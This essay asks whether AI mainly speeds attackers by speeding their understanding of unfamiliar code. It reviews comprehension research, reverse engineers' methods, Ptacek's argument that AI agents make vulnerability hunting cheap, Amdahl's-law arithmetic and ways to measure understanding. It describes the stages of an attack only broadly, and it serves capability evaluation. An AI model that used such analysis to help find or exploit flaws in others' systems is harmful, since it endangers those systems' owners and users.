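# Measuring how much AI speeds up the understanding of unfamiliar code, and what this says about attack capability

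## Understanding unfamiliar code and its place in an attack

Program comprehension is the work of building a mental model of what software does and how its parts fit together. The research field that studies this work has the same name and is about fifty years old. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that developers spend more than half their time understanding existing code. Often that code is unfamiliar, meaning that the reader did not write it and has not worked on it before.

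Understanding unfamiliar code also matters for computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use one to gain something the system should forbid, such as another person's files or control of the machine. Someone looking for a vulnerability in a stranger's program, whether to fix it or abuse it, usually first has to work out what the program does. AI models can help with that. Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what a person achieves, or how fast, compared with a similar person working without it.

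How hard a program is to understand depends on the form it comes in. Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python, with comments and meaningful names. A compiler translates it into compiled code, the machine instructions that a processor runs, and discards the comments and many of the names. Companies often ship only this compiled version, the "binary". Reverse engineering means working out how a program behaves from the compiled form, without the source. A disassembler lists the machine instructions, and a decompiler turns them into readable code that approximates the source, but the analyst still has a lot of work to do. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists the knowledge this work requires, which includes file formats, the instruction sets of different processors, the ways compilers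 rearrange code, the internals of operating systems, and the tricks some programmers use to make their programs hard to analyse.

### Theories of program comprehension

Researchers studied code comprehension for decades without agreeing on what it was. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, observed that most experimenters treated it as whatever their tasks measured. Wyrich defines it as both the deliberate attempt to infer what source code means and the degree to which the attempt succeeds. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and a complete mental model is not always the right goal, since finding a bug requires a different picture of the code than explaining all of it. Wyrich also distinguishes between what the code does, what it should do, and what its author had in mind. Many vulnerabilities lie in a mismatch between the first two, so a reader who knows only one of them can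 miss the flaw.

Theories of how people come to understand code are older than the definition. Ruven Brooks sketched the "top-down" theory in 1978 and developed it in 1983. In this theory, a programmer turns a real-world task, such as invoicing, into code through several intermediate layers, and a reader has to rebuild the links between those layers. Tiemens (1989) describes the procedure in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*. The reader forms a first hypothesis as soon as any information is available, and the program's name may be enough to suggest that it produces invoices. The reader then derives narrower hypotheses from the first until one is specific enough to check against the code.

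The checking relies on beacons, which are visible details that point to a familiar structure. For example, a pair of loops that compare and swap two values is a beacon for sorting. When a hypothesis holds up, the reader assigns lines of code to it and returns to the next open hypothesis. Comprehension is complete when every hypothesis has code assigned to it and no lines are left over. Readers can get stuck. Tiemens notes that they seldom think of many alternatives and tend to reinterpret the code to fit the guess they already have.

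Susan Wiedenbeck tested the idea of beacons by having programmers study a program briefly and then recall it. Experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the other lines, a statistically significant difference. Novices recalled only 13% of the beacon lines and 30% of the others, but this gap is partly an artefact, because they mostly remembered the top of the program and many of the beacons were deep inside it.

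In the "bottom-up" theory, readers start from the program's text. Shneiderman and Mayer proposed in 1979 that readers recognise what a small group of statements does, treat the group as one chunk, and combine chunks into larger ones until they have the whole program. Nancy Pennington published the best-known evidence for this theory in a 1987 journal article. *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986), the report version of that article, takes a fifteen-line program that averages customers' orders and describes it in four ways: by its goals, by what happens to each piece of data, by the order in which the steps run (the control flow), and by the conditions that trigger each action. Each description makes some facts plain and hides others. For instance, a reader cannot tell from the list of goals whether the program goes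 through the customers once or twice.

Pennington studied which description of a program experts build first. Eighty professional programmers read short programs and took tests of comprehension and recognition, and in a second study forty professionals studied and then modified longer ones. In both studies, the programmers understood control flow first. After reading the short programs, they answered questions about control flow more accurately than questions about function. *What model(s) for program understanding?* also highlights this result. Pennington concluded that readers first build a "program model" of which steps run in which order, and only later a "situation model" of what the steps mean in the world. For example, a reader would first understand that a line subtracts one number from another, and later that it reduces the stock by the number of circuit boards sold. In the second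 study, however, the programmers' task seemed to influence which kind of relation dominated later on.

In *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995) compared six models, including their own, and concluded that neither top-down nor bottom-up reading accounts for everything programmers do with new code. Readers without experience of the same type of code have nothing to form top-down hypotheses from. Pennington's model leaves out knowledge of software design and of the field in which the program is used. In von Mayrhauser and Vans's integrated model, the reader can switch between directions at any moment. For example, a reader working statement by statement spots a beacon for sorting, hypothesizes that the code sorts something, and looks for support. If the reader then reaches a section that makes no sense, they go back to working statement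 by statement, keeping what they have learned from the hypothesis so far.

This view is still accepted. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) also describes developers as combining top-down and bottom-up reading according to task and context, with top-down reading the more efficient of the two. An expert's speed on an unfamiliar codebase should therefore depend a good deal on how much of it resembles code the expert has seen elsewhere. For that reason alone, two experts with equal years of practice may understand the same program at very different speeds.

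The experiments behind these theories mostly used small programs. Von Mayrhauser and Vans tabulated them in 1995 and found only one study of the elements of comprehension that used a program of more than 40,000 lines, and two that used programs of between 900 and 40,000 lines. With large programs, programmers must also decide how much to read. Littman and colleagues found that some programmers traced the flow of data through a whole program before changing it, while others read only the parts the job seemed to require. The systematic readers did better at the modification. Koenemann and Robertson later found that programmers read code as needed. According to Wyrich, they saw comprehension as mainly top-down, with programmers reading bottom-up when code was directly relevant or when they ran out of hypotheses.

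### How reverse engineers work

Most of this research studied people who had the source code. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) examined how far its findings apply to people working without it. They recruited participants through online forums, conferences, hacking-competition teams and companies that run reward schemes for reported flaws. Of the 68 people who responded, 42 had at least three years' experience and rated their own skill at three or more out of five. Between October 2018 and January 2019, 16 of those 42 took part. Eleven looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware (harmful software) and one did both.

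Each participant chose a program they had recently reverse engineered and went through the steps again with the same tools, usually on a shared screen. The interviewer, who had six years of professional reverse engineering experience, asked what they were trying to find out, what they expected, and why they had picked one function or method over another. Sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, while the original work had taken from several hours to weeks.

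Votipka and colleagues divided the process they observed into three phases. In the overview phase, the analyst tries to get a rough picture of the program and decides where to look. Fifteen of the sixteen analysts listed the program's text strings and its calls to ready-made system functions, and seven ran the program to see what it did. Five said they sometimes skip this phase when it is obvious where the interesting behaviour begins.

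In sub-component scanning, the analyst skims selected parts for beacons. One malware analyst saw a list of well-known web addresses, then calls that open a connection, then a test of the result, and inferred that the code was checking whether the machine was online. Another participant noticed a function counting from 0 to 51 in a practice program, thought of a deck of cards, and stopped reading the function.

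Focused experimentation begins once the analyst has a specific question. Thirteen participants answered such questions by running the program under chosen conditions. Others compared the program with something they already understood. For example, one analyst who suspected that a piece of malware used a known encryption method downloaded a public version of the method, planning to run both on the same blank file and compare the results. The answers guide further scanning, which raises new questions, until the analyst reaches the goal. Nine participants sometimes read code line by line, when it was short and simple or the program was difficult to run, but Votipka and colleagues saw nobody read more than 50 lines that way.

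Skilled reverse engineering therefore involves a lot of deciding what not to read. The survey *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024) likewise reports that experts recognise sooner than novices what they can ignore.

Much here is familiar from the studies of developers. Reverse engineers form hypotheses, look for beacons, and test their guesses by reading or running the code. Votipka and colleagues found the main differences in three places:

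- Developers rarely need an overview. They usually know from the bug report or the requested change which area of code to look at, and they have documentation and colleagues to ask.
- Reverse engineers use a wider range of beacons. Developers struggle when somebody has scrambled the variable names, whereas reverse engineers fall back on the shape of the control flow and on traces that the compiler leaves behind.
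- Comparing a program's output with that of another implementation did not appear in the earlier literature on developers at all.

Votipka and colleagues were surprised to find that malware analysts and vulnerability hunters followed the same process and differed only in which functions they paid attention to. This suggests that measuring comprehension in defensive analysts may tell us something about people who look for flaws. But the study included only five malware analysts, one of whom also hunted vulnerabilities, and the researchers warn that a study of this kind cannot show how common a behaviour is or how well it works. Participants were also going back over work whose outcome they already knew, which probably made it look tidier than it had been, although the interviewer did ask about dead ends. All of them were experienced, and the sessions took place years before analysts could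 ask a capable language model about a binary.

Reverse engineering also puts a heavy load on memory. One participant could hold about two operations in mind and wrote down anything beyond that. Fourteen participants renamed variables as they went, and fourteen took notes. *A Cognitive Approach to Improving Binary Reverse Engineering with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) also reports strain on working memory and reliance on external aids as recurring findings. A language model can quickly produce labels, summaries and notes, so AI assistance could plausibly save time here even when the analyst makes all the decisions.

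### From reading a program to running an attack

An attack that relies on a new flaw has four broad stages: reading the program, finding a vulnerability in it, building an exploit, and using the exploit in an operation against a real target. Teaching slides from the University of Maryland divide the first two stages into gathering information, understanding the program, identifying its attack surface (the parts that outsiders' input can reach), exploring those parts, and recognising a vulnerability. A well-meaning researcher then reports the vulnerability. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* adds a step for choosing the target.

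Reading code and finding bugs overlap more than the list implies. Gilmore found that programmers who were debugging were more likely to notice bugs deeper in a program's structure, and took this as a sign that people detect bugs while they are still working out the code, rather than by checking it against a finished mental model. One of Votipka's participants, for example, wondered whether a program could ever read a piece of memory before anything had been written there, which would have been a flaw. He followed the four routes through the relevant function. Two wrote to the memory, and the other two returned a value that made the program quit before the memory was read. There was no flaw, but he could learn that only by understanding how two functions worked together.

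Votipka's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, calls reverse engineering an essential and time-consuming part of finding vulnerabilities. But people can find some flaws without understanding the program. Automated tools can feed it large numbers of altered inputs and record which ones make it fail, and the person running the tool may know little about the code. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues had non-experts carry out small tasks for an automated system while treating the program as a closed box, and the combination outperformed the best fully automated systems. Only one of Votipka's sixteen experts used automated input testing, and he waited until he had "a good feel for the inputs" and knew where to aim it. Understanding the program is still the usual way to find a flaw, and it makes automated methods more productive.

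Building an exploit takes a narrower and more exact understanding. The rest of the program may no longer matter, but the builder has to know precisely how the code around the flaw behaves and which protections could block the exploit. Modern systems include defences that stop attackers from using a flaw without removing it, so a vulnerability does not guarantee an exploit. The skills also differ somewhat, and a person who reads code quickly may still fail at this stage.

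Understanding code matters less during the operation itself. The attackers have to reach the victim's system, move from the first machine to the ones that hold something valuable, and take or damage it before anyone intervenes. To do this, they need to know about networks, accounts and the organisation's habits. They may have to read code again if they come across unfamiliar software.

Many attacks do not require the attacker to read any code. In phishing, the attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. This can work even if the victim's software has no flaws, and so can logging in with a stolen or easily guessed password. An attacker can also take an exploit that someone else built and try it on machines that have not been patched. Whoever built the exploit had to understand the program, but the people who reuse it do not. If a vulnerability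 is public but no exploit for it is circulating, the attacker knows roughly where the flaw is and can leave most of the program unread, but still has to understand the code around the flaw.

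## Stating the claim that understanding is the main route

People who say that AI helps attackers mainly by helping them understand code may mean any of three things:

- Necessity: nobody can attack a new flaw without first understanding the program that contains it.
- Share: most of what AI adds to attack capability comes from faster understanding, rather than from help with spotting flaws, building exploits or running operations.
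- Precedence: gains in understanding appear before gains in attack capability, and so give some warning of them.

One of these can be true while the others are false. Understanding could be necessary but take so little of an expert's time that speeding it up changes hardly anything. It could also be a useful early sign without being a cause, if models tend to get good at explaining code before they get good at exploiting it. A finding that AI halves the time experts need to understand a program therefore doesn't by itself establish any of the three.

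### What would count as evidence

One person who found and exploited an unknown flaw but could not answer basic questions about the program would refute the strict version of the necessity claim. An experiment in *The Industrial Age of Hacking* offers a partial counterexample. Researchers from the US armed forces and the National Security Agency split twelve US Cyber Command staff into two teams to work on software for internet routers. Each team spent one week studying two programs in depth. In another week, it chose from about 1,000 programs, did only the work needed to start automated testing, and quickly gave up on anything difficult. The researchers then ran each team's tests three times, for 24 hours each time. Tests from the in-depth weeks found between 2 and 4 distinct bugs per run, while tests from the shallow weeks found between 23 and 49.

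These bugs were crashes, and the researchers did not establish that an attacker could use them. They also accept that the two programs chosen for deep study were harder than average, and that a pool of 1,000 programs has more bugs in it. Even in the shallow weeks, participants had to learn enough about each program to build it, run it and feed it input. The result counts against the idea that finding bugs requires a thorough mental model of a program, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that it requires some understanding of the right parts. The same paper also cites a success for deep study, in which a Google team found 26 bugs in Apple's Safari browser over a year, after work that required a good deal of program understanding.

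Testing the share claim requires comparing kinds of help. The claim looks right if people who use a model only to explain code gain nearly as much as people who use it for everything. It looks wrong if most of the gain appears only when the model also looks for flaws or writes the exploit, or if people with AI often succeed but cannot explain the program they attacked. Qiao and colleagues found something similar in ordinary programming, where fifteen graduate students completed more work in an unfamiliar codebase with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot but showed no corresponding gain in comprehension.

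To support the precedence claim, researchers would need to test successive models on both comprehension and exploitation, and find that comprehension scores rise first, early enough for someone to act. If the two scores rise together, the claim fails even if understanding is necessary for exploitation. The difficulty of the tests also matters, because models will pass easy questions about code before they pass hard exploitation tasks, and that order may reflect only how the testers picked the questions.

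All three claims also don't specify whose understanding they refer to. An expert who consults an AI still has to build a mental model of the program, but someone who has an AI agent do the whole job may understand nothing about the target. One can say that the agent understands the code, but that is a different claim, and a study of how fast experts learn with AI cannot test it.

### Ptacek's argument and the replies

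This ambiguity matters for an argument Thomas Ptacek made in March 2026 in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. Ptacek spent fifteen years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, and his premise is that a shortage of expert attention has protected software, along with good engineering. Vulnerabilities tend to be outside the parts of a program that deal with security, such as password storage. Researchers find them by following outsiders' input through the components that handle it, many of which are obscure.

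Ptacek's main example is fonts. Top exploit developers once knew odd details about how software draws text, because font code is complicated and handles a lot of data that an attacker can control. They had no interest in fonts themselves, but they spent a long time learning this code because it gave them a way into web browsers, which are valuable and prestigious targets. Few experts would put the same effort into a printer or a router. Regional banks and hospital chains are full of such devices, and patching one may require someone to drive to it and press a button. According to Ptacek, businesses have been relying on the best attackers not bothering with these devices.

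Ptacek argues that AI agents end this shortage. Before it sees the target, a model has already learned a great deal about how large bodies of source code fit together, as well as the documented types of flaw. Finding a vulnerability then largely means searching for known types of flaw that an attacker can reach. The agent can keep searching without getting bored, and it can test its own results because an exploit either works or doesn't. Ptacek's evidence is a conversation with Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities. Carlini used a general coding agent without the specialised analysis tools Ptacek had expected, and Ptacek puts the success rate of the process at almost 100%.

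This supports the necessity claim for the past, when experts had to learn the font code. It supports the share claim much less. In Ptacek's account, the agent does the whole search, and the human no longer has to learn anything about the component. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, summarizes the reasons agents are so good at this work as built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force. Only the built-in knowledge resembles understanding, and the model has it before reading the program.

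Ptacek also says that researchers have spent 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on enormous jigsaw puzzles, and that AI can now solve these puzzles. The 80% is an experienced practitioner's figure of speech, and the puzzles include more than reading code, so it shouldn't be read as the share of time spent on comprehension. Elsewhere in the essay, Ptacek calls reverse engineering "mostly a speed-bump" even for entry-level teams. If so, help with understanding compiled programs would save these teams little time.

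Ptacek discussed the forecast with veteran researchers. None disagreed with its direction, but two had reservations about how far it would go. A friend at a large software company thought that layered defences would keep exploits difficult to build even once agents had made vulnerabilities easy to find. Modern systems isolate programs from each other and from the core of the operating system, so an attacker may need to get through several barriers. Ptacek answers that, for an agent, each extra layer is the same problem again. The friend also expected people who can combine agents with specialised program-analysis tools to have an advantage.

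The other researcher agreed that agents would produce working attacks on new flaws in nearly everything, but thought these would be variations on published work. The best people have never written down much of what they know, and it was unclear whether agents could rediscover it. Ptacek accepts that this leaves a role for the very best human researchers, but replies that most exploit development is not new science and that the most damaging findings of those fifteen years tended to be the boring ones.

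Both objections matter for the share claim. If layered defences hold, building the exploit becomes the bottleneck as soon as understanding the code becomes easy. If undocumented technique sets the best attackers apart, even a model that explains programs perfectly may not supply it.

About a week later, Jericho, a self-described AI sceptic, published a reply titled *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*. Jericho accepts the direction of change but questions its speed. A couple of years earlier, Jericho had asked ChatGPT to find a simple type of web flaw in a code repository. Every vulnerability it reported was false, and some were in files that did not exist. That test is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Jericho also believes that results like Carlini's require considerable special training, which does not fit Ptacek's account of how Carlini worked.

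The reply is stronger on which attacks matter. Layered defences make it harder to exploit errors in how a program handles memory, but they don't protect a website that lets outsiders send commands to its database. Jericho adds that most hacking doesn't need high-end vulnerabilities, since professional testers still take over company networks every day with old, familiar methods. If so, the share claim could be true of attacks on new flaws but may not be true of attacks in general. Jericho also points out that AI products introduce new flaws. One agent program, OpenClaw, had 265 disclosed vulnerabilities in 69 days. Such flaws give attackers more targets even if no one understands code any faster.

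### How much time understanding takes

Whether faster understanding could account for most of AI's contribution depends partly on how much of the work is understanding. For software developers, Qiao and colleagues put understanding at 52–70% of working time, and Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, put it at 58–70%. The 58% and 70% figures come from two field studies that recorded what developers did at their computers.

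The 70% comes from Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, in *I Know What You Did Last Summer*. They logged every keystroke, mouse movement and change of window by 18 developers working in Pharo, an environment for the programming language Smalltalk. They counted a developer as understanding code during pauses of more than a second, while inspecting a running program, and while moving the mouse without clicking, because people often use the pointer to follow the line they are reading. Understanding took up 69.85% of the total time, and pauses alone took up about 65.5% of the total time.

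A developer who stopped for two minutes to look at a phone would therefore have been counted as understanding code, as Minelli and colleagues note. They also note an error in the other direction, that reading documentation outside Pharo did not count. They believed the two errors roughly cancel out but had not checked. The sample was also skewed toward one PhD student, who supplied 407 of the 738 sessions and spent 75% of the time on understanding, while the second-largest contributor spent 53%. The recordings cover 197 hours, not the 700 that some later work attributes to them.

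In *Measuring program comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) followed 78 professionals on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies for a total of 3,148 working hours, using software that also recorded activity in web browsers and document editors. The professionals spent 57.62% of their time on comprehension, 23.96% on navigation (moving around the code and searching for things), 5.02% on editing, and 13.40% on everything else. When two of the developers labelled their own activity by hand, the results differed from the software's by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

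Individual projects differed from the average, with comprehension taking 51.8% of the time on one and 64.05% on another. The lower figure is close to the 52% at the bottom of Qiao and colleagues' range, although they credit that range to three works jointly. Senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones, and people maintaining existing software spent a larger share than people writing new software. Xia and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether navigation is part of comprehension. If it is, the total rises to about 82%.

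Other measurements are lower. Xia and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Ko and colleagues in which ten participants spent about 35% of their time understanding the program. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) reports a median of 50% across 34 software changes, with wide variation, and notes that hard data are scarce.

No measured share has turned up for attackers and vulnerability researchers, though Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues did ask for one. Their paper *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) analysed reports by professional security testers on three commercial programs, and *Understanding the behaviour of hackers while performing attack tasks* (2018) extended the work. The testers had 30 days of full-time work to get past the copy protection in a media player, forge a licence key, or generate valid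 one-time passwords. The programs ranged from about 6,500 to 338,000 lines of code.

The researchers sorted the testers' work into understanding the code, planning the attack, choosing and adapting tools, and defeating protections. They had asked for the proportion of time spent on each activity, but none of the three reports included it, and the testers' companies would not allow screen recording. The study confirms that understanding is a major part of such work but did not establish how large a part. The testers' job was to defeat the protections on a program they already had, and someone looking for an unknown flaw might divide their time differently.

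*Watching over the shoulder of a professional* (Ford, Soneji and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to timing attackers. The researchers analysed 35.6 hours of video, in which 11 hackers solved security puzzles they had not seen before, across 30 videos. Mistakes took up 40% of the time on average. One class of mistake, in the memory operations needed to build an exploit, took up 24%. The puzzles were beginner to intermediate, and the researchers selected only videos that contained at least one mistake, which must push the 40% up. They timed mistakes rather than understanding. Still, if faster reading would not have prevented the exploit-building mistakes, it would not have saved the roughly a quarter of the time that those mistakes took up.

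Attackers may spend a larger or smaller share of their time on understanding code than developers do. Xia and colleagues examined 200 sessions in which a developer spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension. Missing or inadequate comments contributed to 46% of them and meaningless names to 38%. Readers of compiled code have even less information to help them, so they should need more time. But experts seem to spend a smaller share of their time on comprehension than beginners, and hackers in an earlier study cited by Ford and colleagues said that building the exploit can take longer than any other step.

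### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

A simple formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, relates a speed-up in one part of a job to the speed-up of the whole. Suppose a job takes one unit of time and understanding takes a share p of it. If AI makes understanding s times as fast, that part shrinks to p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up factor for the whole job is therefore

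1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With p = 0.6 and s = 4, the new time is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 of the original, so the job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if understanding took no time, the other 0.4 would remain, so the job would go only 2.5 times as fast. The table below illustrates the formula with the shares measured for developers. Nobody knows which row, if any, fits attackers.

| Share of time on understanding | Understanding 2× as fast | 4× | 10× | Instant |
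|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (Ko and colleagues) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 57.6% (Xia and colleagues) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 69.9% (Minelli and colleagues) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 81.6% (Xia and colleagues, with navigation) | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

The ceiling depends heavily on how comprehension is defined. Counting navigation as comprehension raises it from 2.4 to 5.4 in Xia and colleagues' data, although the developers did the same work.

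The formula also gives a rough check on the share claim. If AI made an attack ten times as fast only by speeding up understanding, then understanding must have taken at least 90% of the original time. If that share is implausible, AI must have sped up something else too.

But a large p does not make the share claim true. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 60 of them spent on understanding. If AI makes understanding four times as fast and everything else twice as fast, it saves 45 hours on understanding and 20 on the rest, so understanding accounts for most of the saving. If AI instead makes understanding twice as fast and everything else ten times as fast, it saves 30 hours on understanding and 36 on the rest, so understanding accounts for less than half of the saving even though it took most of the time.

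The calculation assumes that understanding is a separate block of work and that speeding it up leaves the rest unchanged. But Minelli and colleagues found that understanding happens mostly in short pauses between other actions, a finding Wyrich also highlights. Understanding a program better may also prevent later mistakes and so save more time, though checking a model's explanations may use up some of the time gained. The calculation also leaves out attacks that a person could not have carried out without AI, because there is no original time to compare with.

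Finally, the ceiling applies to one expert doing one job. Ptacek's argument is mainly about how many programs receive expert-level attention. Someone who runs a hundred agents on a hundred neglected devices can get far more than 2.5 times as much done, even if each agent is no faster than a human expert.

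## Choosing a measure of understanding

To calculate a speed-up factor for understanding, researchers have to time how long two readers, or two groups of readers, take to understand the program. Observers can't see when a reader understands it, and readers are often wrong about whether they do. Researchers therefore use a comprehension proxy, an observable stand-in for understanding that combines a task with a measure. For example, they may ask what a function returns for a given input (the task) and record how long the answer takes (the measure). Arvan and colleagues point out that neither the task nor the measure means much alone. Counting correct answers shows little about understanding if the questions are trivial or if the experimenter should have recorded something else about the answers.

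The field has no standard proxy for understanding code. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, examined 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019 and found that each had its own design. Hardly any of the experimenters based their tasks or measures on a theory of comprehension, and Wyrich and colleagues suspect that most relied on intuition. The survey covers only experiments in which people built up their understanding from the lines of code, so it offers little guidance on testing the skimming and guessing that experienced reverse engineers do.

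### The proxies in use

Arvan and colleagues updated the survey's counts to March 2026. The most common tasks are answering questions about the code (37 studies), working out what it outputs (30) and summarising it (25). Nine studies asked people to find a bug, and four asked them to fix one.

Wyrich and colleagues object to using tasks such as fixing or extending code to measure understanding, because these require problem-solving as well as comprehension. The objection is stronger in security research, because an experiment that treats finding a vulnerability as proof of understanding can't show whether understanding helps people find vulnerabilities. None of the 95 experiments in the older literature examined what understanding code leads to, so they don't show this either.

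The measures fall into five main families, and many studies use more than one.

**Correctness** (80 studies) is usually measured by the number of right answers, but experimenters have also graded free-text summaries and counted the lines of code people recalled. Recall is a doubtful measure because people can memorize code without knowing its purpose, or understand its purpose but forget the wording.

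**Time** (50 studies) is how long the task takes, normally whether or not the answer is right. Experimenters assume that people take longer over code they find harder to understand. A careless reader who answers quickly and wrongly will seem to understand the code well unless the experimenter also checks the answers.

**Self-rating** (37 studies) is easy to collect, but people overestimate their understanding. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) reuses data that Scalabrino and colleagues collected from 50 students and 13 professional developers. These readers made 440 judgments about whether they had understood a piece of Java code, and in 304 cases they said they had. In 227 of those cases they missed at least one of three check questions, and in 89 they missed at least two. People also use rating scales differently, so one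 reader's "4 out of 5" may be another's "3".

**Physiological signals** (30 studies) include eye movements, brain scans and heart rate (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, 2026). In 2022, Wyrich and colleagues still regarded most of this work as testing whether the methods were feasible. The signals mostly track effort and attention, and a reader can try hard and still misunderstand the program.

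**Combined measures** (6 studies) merge two or more of the others into one number, most often correctness and time.

### How well the proxies match expert judgment

Arvan and colleagues tested 14 common proxies against the judgment of experienced programmers. They used eight Java methods of 18 to 22 lines from large open-source projects, choosing ones that a reader could follow without knowing the rest of the project. One method checks whether a project name is valid, and another calculates an angle from two coordinates.

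Five professional engineers, each with at least ten years' experience, ranked the eight snippets from easiest to hardest. They used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgments after seeing each other's reasons anonymously. In the first round, each engineer separately described what every snippet did, ranked the snippets and explained the ranking. In the second, they read the opposing arguments wherever they had disagreed, and in the third they debated the remaining disagreements anonymously in an online forum. After the first round, the engineers disagreed about which snippet was easier in 13 of the 28 possible pairs, and after the third in only 4.

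Next, 44 computer science students from two US universities read the same snippets in random order. For each snippet, they described what the code did, worked out its output for a given input, answered a question about its syntax (such as where a variable appears), and rated how hard they found it. The researchers ranked the snippets by the students' average on each proxy and compared each ranking with the engineers' using Kendall's tau. This correlation is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order, 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

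| Proxy | Correlation with the engineers' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to work out the output | 0.86 |
| The same, counting only correct answers | 0.79 |
| Time to describe what the code does | 0.71 |
| Self-ratings, on two scales | 0.64 and 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time spent deciding on a difficulty rating | 0.18 |
| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 |
| Correct answers to the syntax question | −0.37 |

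Of the measures tested, the time students took to answer input-output questions performed best. Arvan and colleagues call the self-ratings weak in one place and moderate in another. They also call the grades for free-text summaries weak, although the time students took to write those summaries performed well. The grades may be weak partly because the two people who graded each summary agreed only moderately.

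The syntax questions were close to useless for measuring understanding, because a student can find a variable in a method without knowing what the method is for. Arvan and colleagues therefore advise caution about earlier experiments that relied on such questions or averaged them with better ones.

The ordering held up when the researchers combined the engineers' rankings in other ways or used one engineer at a time. But with only eight snippets, small differences between proxies mean little. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.86 means that two rankings agree on 26 of the 28 pairs, and 0.64 means that they agree on 23, so the best proxy got only three more pairs right than the better self-rating. The correlations were also lower and noisier for individual students than for the average of all 44, which is a problem for anyone studying a handful of experts.

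The snippets were also very short. A person can work out by hand what 20 lines will output, but often can't for a whole program. The experiment also did not test whether people could find their way around a whole program. All the proxy data came from students, as in much of this literature. Arvan and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the studies between 2010 and 2019 included students.

The engineers ranked code, not readers, which is the experiment's most important limit for measuring uplift. The experiment shows which proxies distinguish hard code from easy code when similar people read both. A study of AI assistance has to keep the code the same and distinguish readers who understand it well from readers who don't. A proxy that works for one of these purposes could work poorly for the other.

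A side analysis in the same paper suggests that this may be happening. Students who considered themselves stronger programmers than their classmates gave more correct answers about what the code did and what it would output, but they were not measurably faster at anything. So time was the best guide to which code was hard, but only correctness gave any sign of which students were strong. The evidence is thin because the students rated themselves, but it is a reason not to use response time to compare readers just because it worked so well for comparing code.

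Students also got faster as the session went on, without losing accuracy, probably because they were getting used to the format. If everyone in an AI experiment worked first without AI and then with it, some of the apparent speed-up would come from practice.

### The understanding rate

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, used a combined measure in an experiment on AI assistance in reverse engineering. Each participant wrote an account of a program, and the researchers gave it points from a checklist of facts. They then divided this understanding score by the time spent:

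understanding rate = understanding score / minutes.

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. Some evidence supports using the rate, since self-described experts had a higher rate than novices when both worked without AI. The rate also allows comparisons between people who worked for different lengths of time.

Points per minute can rank readers in the wrong order. Suppose one reader earns 5 points in 65 minutes, or about 0.077 points a minute, and another earns 3 points in 30 minutes, or 0.10 points a minute. The second reader's rate is 30% higher, even though they know less about the program. The first reader's figures are close to the average for experts in the experiment, who earned 5.38 points in about 65 minutes on one of the two programs.

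The two readers could be the same person at different times. People usually notice the obvious facts about a program first and take longer to find the subtle ones, so their rate tends to fall as they work. A participant who noticed one thing and stopped after five minutes would have a rate of 0.20, higher than either reader's. Basque and colleagues let participants decide when they had understood enough, so the rate partly reflects how long each participant was willing to keep working.

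This can distort a comparison between people with and without AI in either direction. If the model's explanations make people feel finished sooner, they may stop at 3 points in 30 minutes instead of going on to 5 points in 65. Their rate goes up, although they learned no faster. In the other direction, a reader might get stuck without AI and give up at 3 points after 30 minutes, but reach 7 points in 80 minutes with it. The rate falls from 0.10 to about 0.088 points per minute, although the reader understands more than twice as much.

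Psychologists have the same problem in reaction-time experiments, where people can give up accuracy to gain speed. Their oldest combined measure, the inverse efficiency score, divides the average time for correct answers by the proportion of correct answers. For example, a person who averages 900 milliseconds and gets 90% right has a score of 1,000 milliseconds, as *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* explains. The understanding rate is roughly the reciprocal of this score. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* calls the inverse efficiency score arbitrary, because we can't know whether speed and accuracy count equally in it.

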